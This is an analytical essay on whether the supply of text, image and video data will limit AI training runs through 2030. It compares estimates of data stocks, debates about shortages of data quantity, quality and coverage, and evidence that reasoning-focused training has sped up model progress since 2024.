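The scaling report's highest estimate for a training run in 2030 is more than 3,000 times its lowest. Much of that width comes from the compute-optimal rule, under which compute grows with the square of the data. The underlying estimates run from 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens, a factor of 51:

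0.3 × (4.5 × 10¹⁴)² ≈ 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP

0.3 × (2.3 × 10¹⁶)² ≈ 1.6 × 10³² FLOP

The range in tokens is wide because it comes from multiplying several uncertain numbers. The report illustrates the high end with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video, twice its central count. At 100 tokens each instead of 22, the images and video add 4 quadrillion tokens, for a total of 6 quadrillion. The stock then doubles to 12 quadrillion by 2030, and filtering removes 80 percent, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion. Ten passes over that make 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20 quadrillion.

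The actual range comes from a simulation that draws each number at random from plausible values. It assumes that the stocks of text, images and video tend to be large or small together, so errors in one are less likely to offset errors in another.

The example also counts the tenth pass over the data as much as the first. If repeated tokens count half as much as new ones, the total falls from 24 quadrillion to about 13 quadrillion. The number of tokens per image is even less certain.

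The 51-fold range amounts to only 5.7 years of growth if datasets double every year. At the low end, data would limit training before electricity or chips did, capping runs at 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP when the report considers 2 × 10²⁹ feasible by 2030. Compute growing fourfold a year would cover that gap in about ten months. At the high end, developers would reach the other limits long before they ran out of data.

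### A tenfold stock in 2025

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI gave a much larger estimate, that other media might increase the public stock of data "10x or more", enough for datasets to keep growing until 2030. Its summary of the evidence says that training runs could plausibly exhaust public text before 2027.

The two dates are only loosely consistent. If datasets start from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025 and grow 2.7-fold a year, they reach about 190 trillion by the start of 2027. Text would run out by then only if the stock were near the low end of the report's range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. A stock of 300 trillion would last until mid-2027, and one ten times as large would last until late 2029.

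The increase from a doubling to a tenfold stock probably reflects a different way of counting tokens. The report says that it depends on existing methods of encoding images and video. For 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video to add nine times as much as 500 trillion tokens of text, each would have to be worth

4,500 trillion / 20 trillion = 225 tokens

That is ten times the central rate from 2024 and close to the 255 tokens that OpenAI charged for an image that year. If this rate is the source of the tenfold figure, the later report counted more tokens per second of video but hardly any more video. The extra 2.3 years would be real only if a model learned correspondingly more from each second.

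Epoch AI similarly requires that other media improve valuable abilities about as much as their volume suggests, and it is unsure whether developers will keep expanding training on them. It also argues that data need not stop growth before 2030 if either synthetic data or non-text media, such as video, works well, so its forecast doesn't depend on video being a good substitute for text.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

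In 2026, much of the debate was about which skills the existing data leaves out. Tom Davidson of Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A shortage of quantity means a developer needs more data like what it already has. A shortage of quality means the data shows the right skills, but not performed well enough. A shortage of coverage means some skills are missing altogether, such as how to operate a particular factory machine.

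The delay formula accounts only for the quantity of data. A million more hours of street scenes would delay the point at which a developer runs out of video, but they wouldn't teach a model to repair a pump. A few thousand hours of pump repairs could be very valuable even though they would barely change the formula's result.

Will DePue (willdepue) thinks the main limit is what the training data covers. In this account, the internet was a one-time supply of data, built up over decades by people who weren't trying to train AI. Reinforcement learning then eased the limit for a while, because the web also had many mathematics and programming tasks with checkable answers, but developers are now running short of hard ones. DePue expects that models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as at programming if they had comparable data for those fields. More efficient training wouldn't make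 up for the missing data, because no method can learn a procedure that appears nowhere in its data.

If DePue is right, most of YouTube would do little to relieve the shortage. The valuable recordings would be of ordinary work that people rarely film, including their screens and the conversations in which they settle problems. DePue also argues that such data becomes more valuable as models improve. A small dataset might be worth a high price if it let a system do all of a job instead of 99 percent.

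Davidson agrees that AI companies lack data on most jobs but expects them to get it quickly. The argument depends on AI first automating AI research and then finding a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Past software progress has let models reach the same ability with less compute and data, so Davidson doesn't think this stage requires ever larger datasets. Data quality would be a harder problem, because once models surpass the best people, developers can no longer improve the data by copying experts, and the models have to produce better examples themselves. Davidson expects this and other data problems to slow progress, but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time this stage takes.

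The new method would then have to learn jobs outside the data center. Davidson points out that a model trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, worked for both games. For each job, 1,000 people wearing head cameras and recording their screens could produce about 300 years of experience in four months.

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours of recordings per job, or 16 times as much as the head-camera footage NVIDIA gathered for Cosmos 3. At $15 an hour, the recordings for one job would cost about $10 million. Covering 1,000 jobs would cost about $10 billion and produce a little over a quarter as many hours as YouTube has. On this view, the total amount of existing video matters little compared with whether companies will let anyone record their employees. Davidson thinks many will if only they can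 use the resulting model.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, quotes several people who expect this to take longer. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, considers a case in which every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and narrates their work. Reed thinks developers would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use such data would take more time. Delays like these could add several years.

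Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training tasks for AI developers, says that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Reinforcement learning needs a clearly defined task and a score, and a day of footage usually has neither. People who can turn footage into good exercises are also scarce. These problems are a reason not to count all recorded hours as training data, though McIntyre says this could change.

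The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, then a sceptic, suspected that models would need enormous numbers of expert demonstrations in every field. If so, even 300 years of recordings per job might not be enough. The article also compares a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with the self-driving company Waymo, which needed vastly more practice. Davidson takes the teenager as proof that a better learning method is possible. The sceptics see the long development of self-driving cars as a warning about how slowly machines learn where mistakes are dangerous.

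The disagreement is therefore mostly about how efficiently future models will learn from recordings. Davidson's plan needs a method that doesn't exist yet. With current methods, McIntyre's objection seems stronger, and a developer would probably gain more from a small set of well-labelled recordings than from a huge collection of raw footage.

### What has happened since 2024

Developers have not yet reached the point at which text would run out according to the 2024 forecast. Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at 10 percent. Datasets then grew about as fast as they had projected. Qwen3, released in April 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3 a year earlier.

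GPT-6 Astra's training compute requires 56 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the effective stock of text. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will require the full stock of 300 trillion tokens in late 2028. Continued progress in 2025 and 2026 is therefore consistent with the forecast.

Reasoning training appears to account for much of that progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the best score rose from 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra two years later.

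DeepSeek's V3 and R1, released within a month of each other, are useful to compare because R1 has the same base model but much more reinforcement learning. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. That gain equals about a year of progress among models without reasoning training, and it required only tens of millions of tokens from people. OpenAI's models also suggest that reasoning training helps. GPT-4.5 used more training compute than its successor, GPT-5, but scored 137.6, below the 142.7 of o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier.

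Epoch AI also found strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures, including the length of the tasks that models can complete. Reasoning models seem to be the cause, but Epoch AI dated the change in another analysis to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released. Either the date is imprecise or something else had already started to speed up progress.

These results are good evidence that models can improve quickly without a matching increase in human data. They weaken any forecast that assumes progress will end when new text runs out. Progress might still have been faster with more good text, as Davidson believes, so the results don't show that data has no effect.

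The rapid gains from reinforcement learning may also be partly temporary. Developers could increase its compute very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but once it is a large part, its compute can't grow much faster than the whole budget. If DePue is right about the supply of hard tasks, a shortage could also slow the gains.

None of this tests whether video can replace text, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which doesn't require video, can explain much of the acceleration. The index also provides little evidence about whether video generators or robots have enough recordings, because it mostly measures performance on written tasks. Reinforcement learning may do less to make up for missing data in those models. Software can check a proof, but it is much harder to check whether a generated clip shows liquid pouring correctly or whether a robot has folded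 a shirt well.
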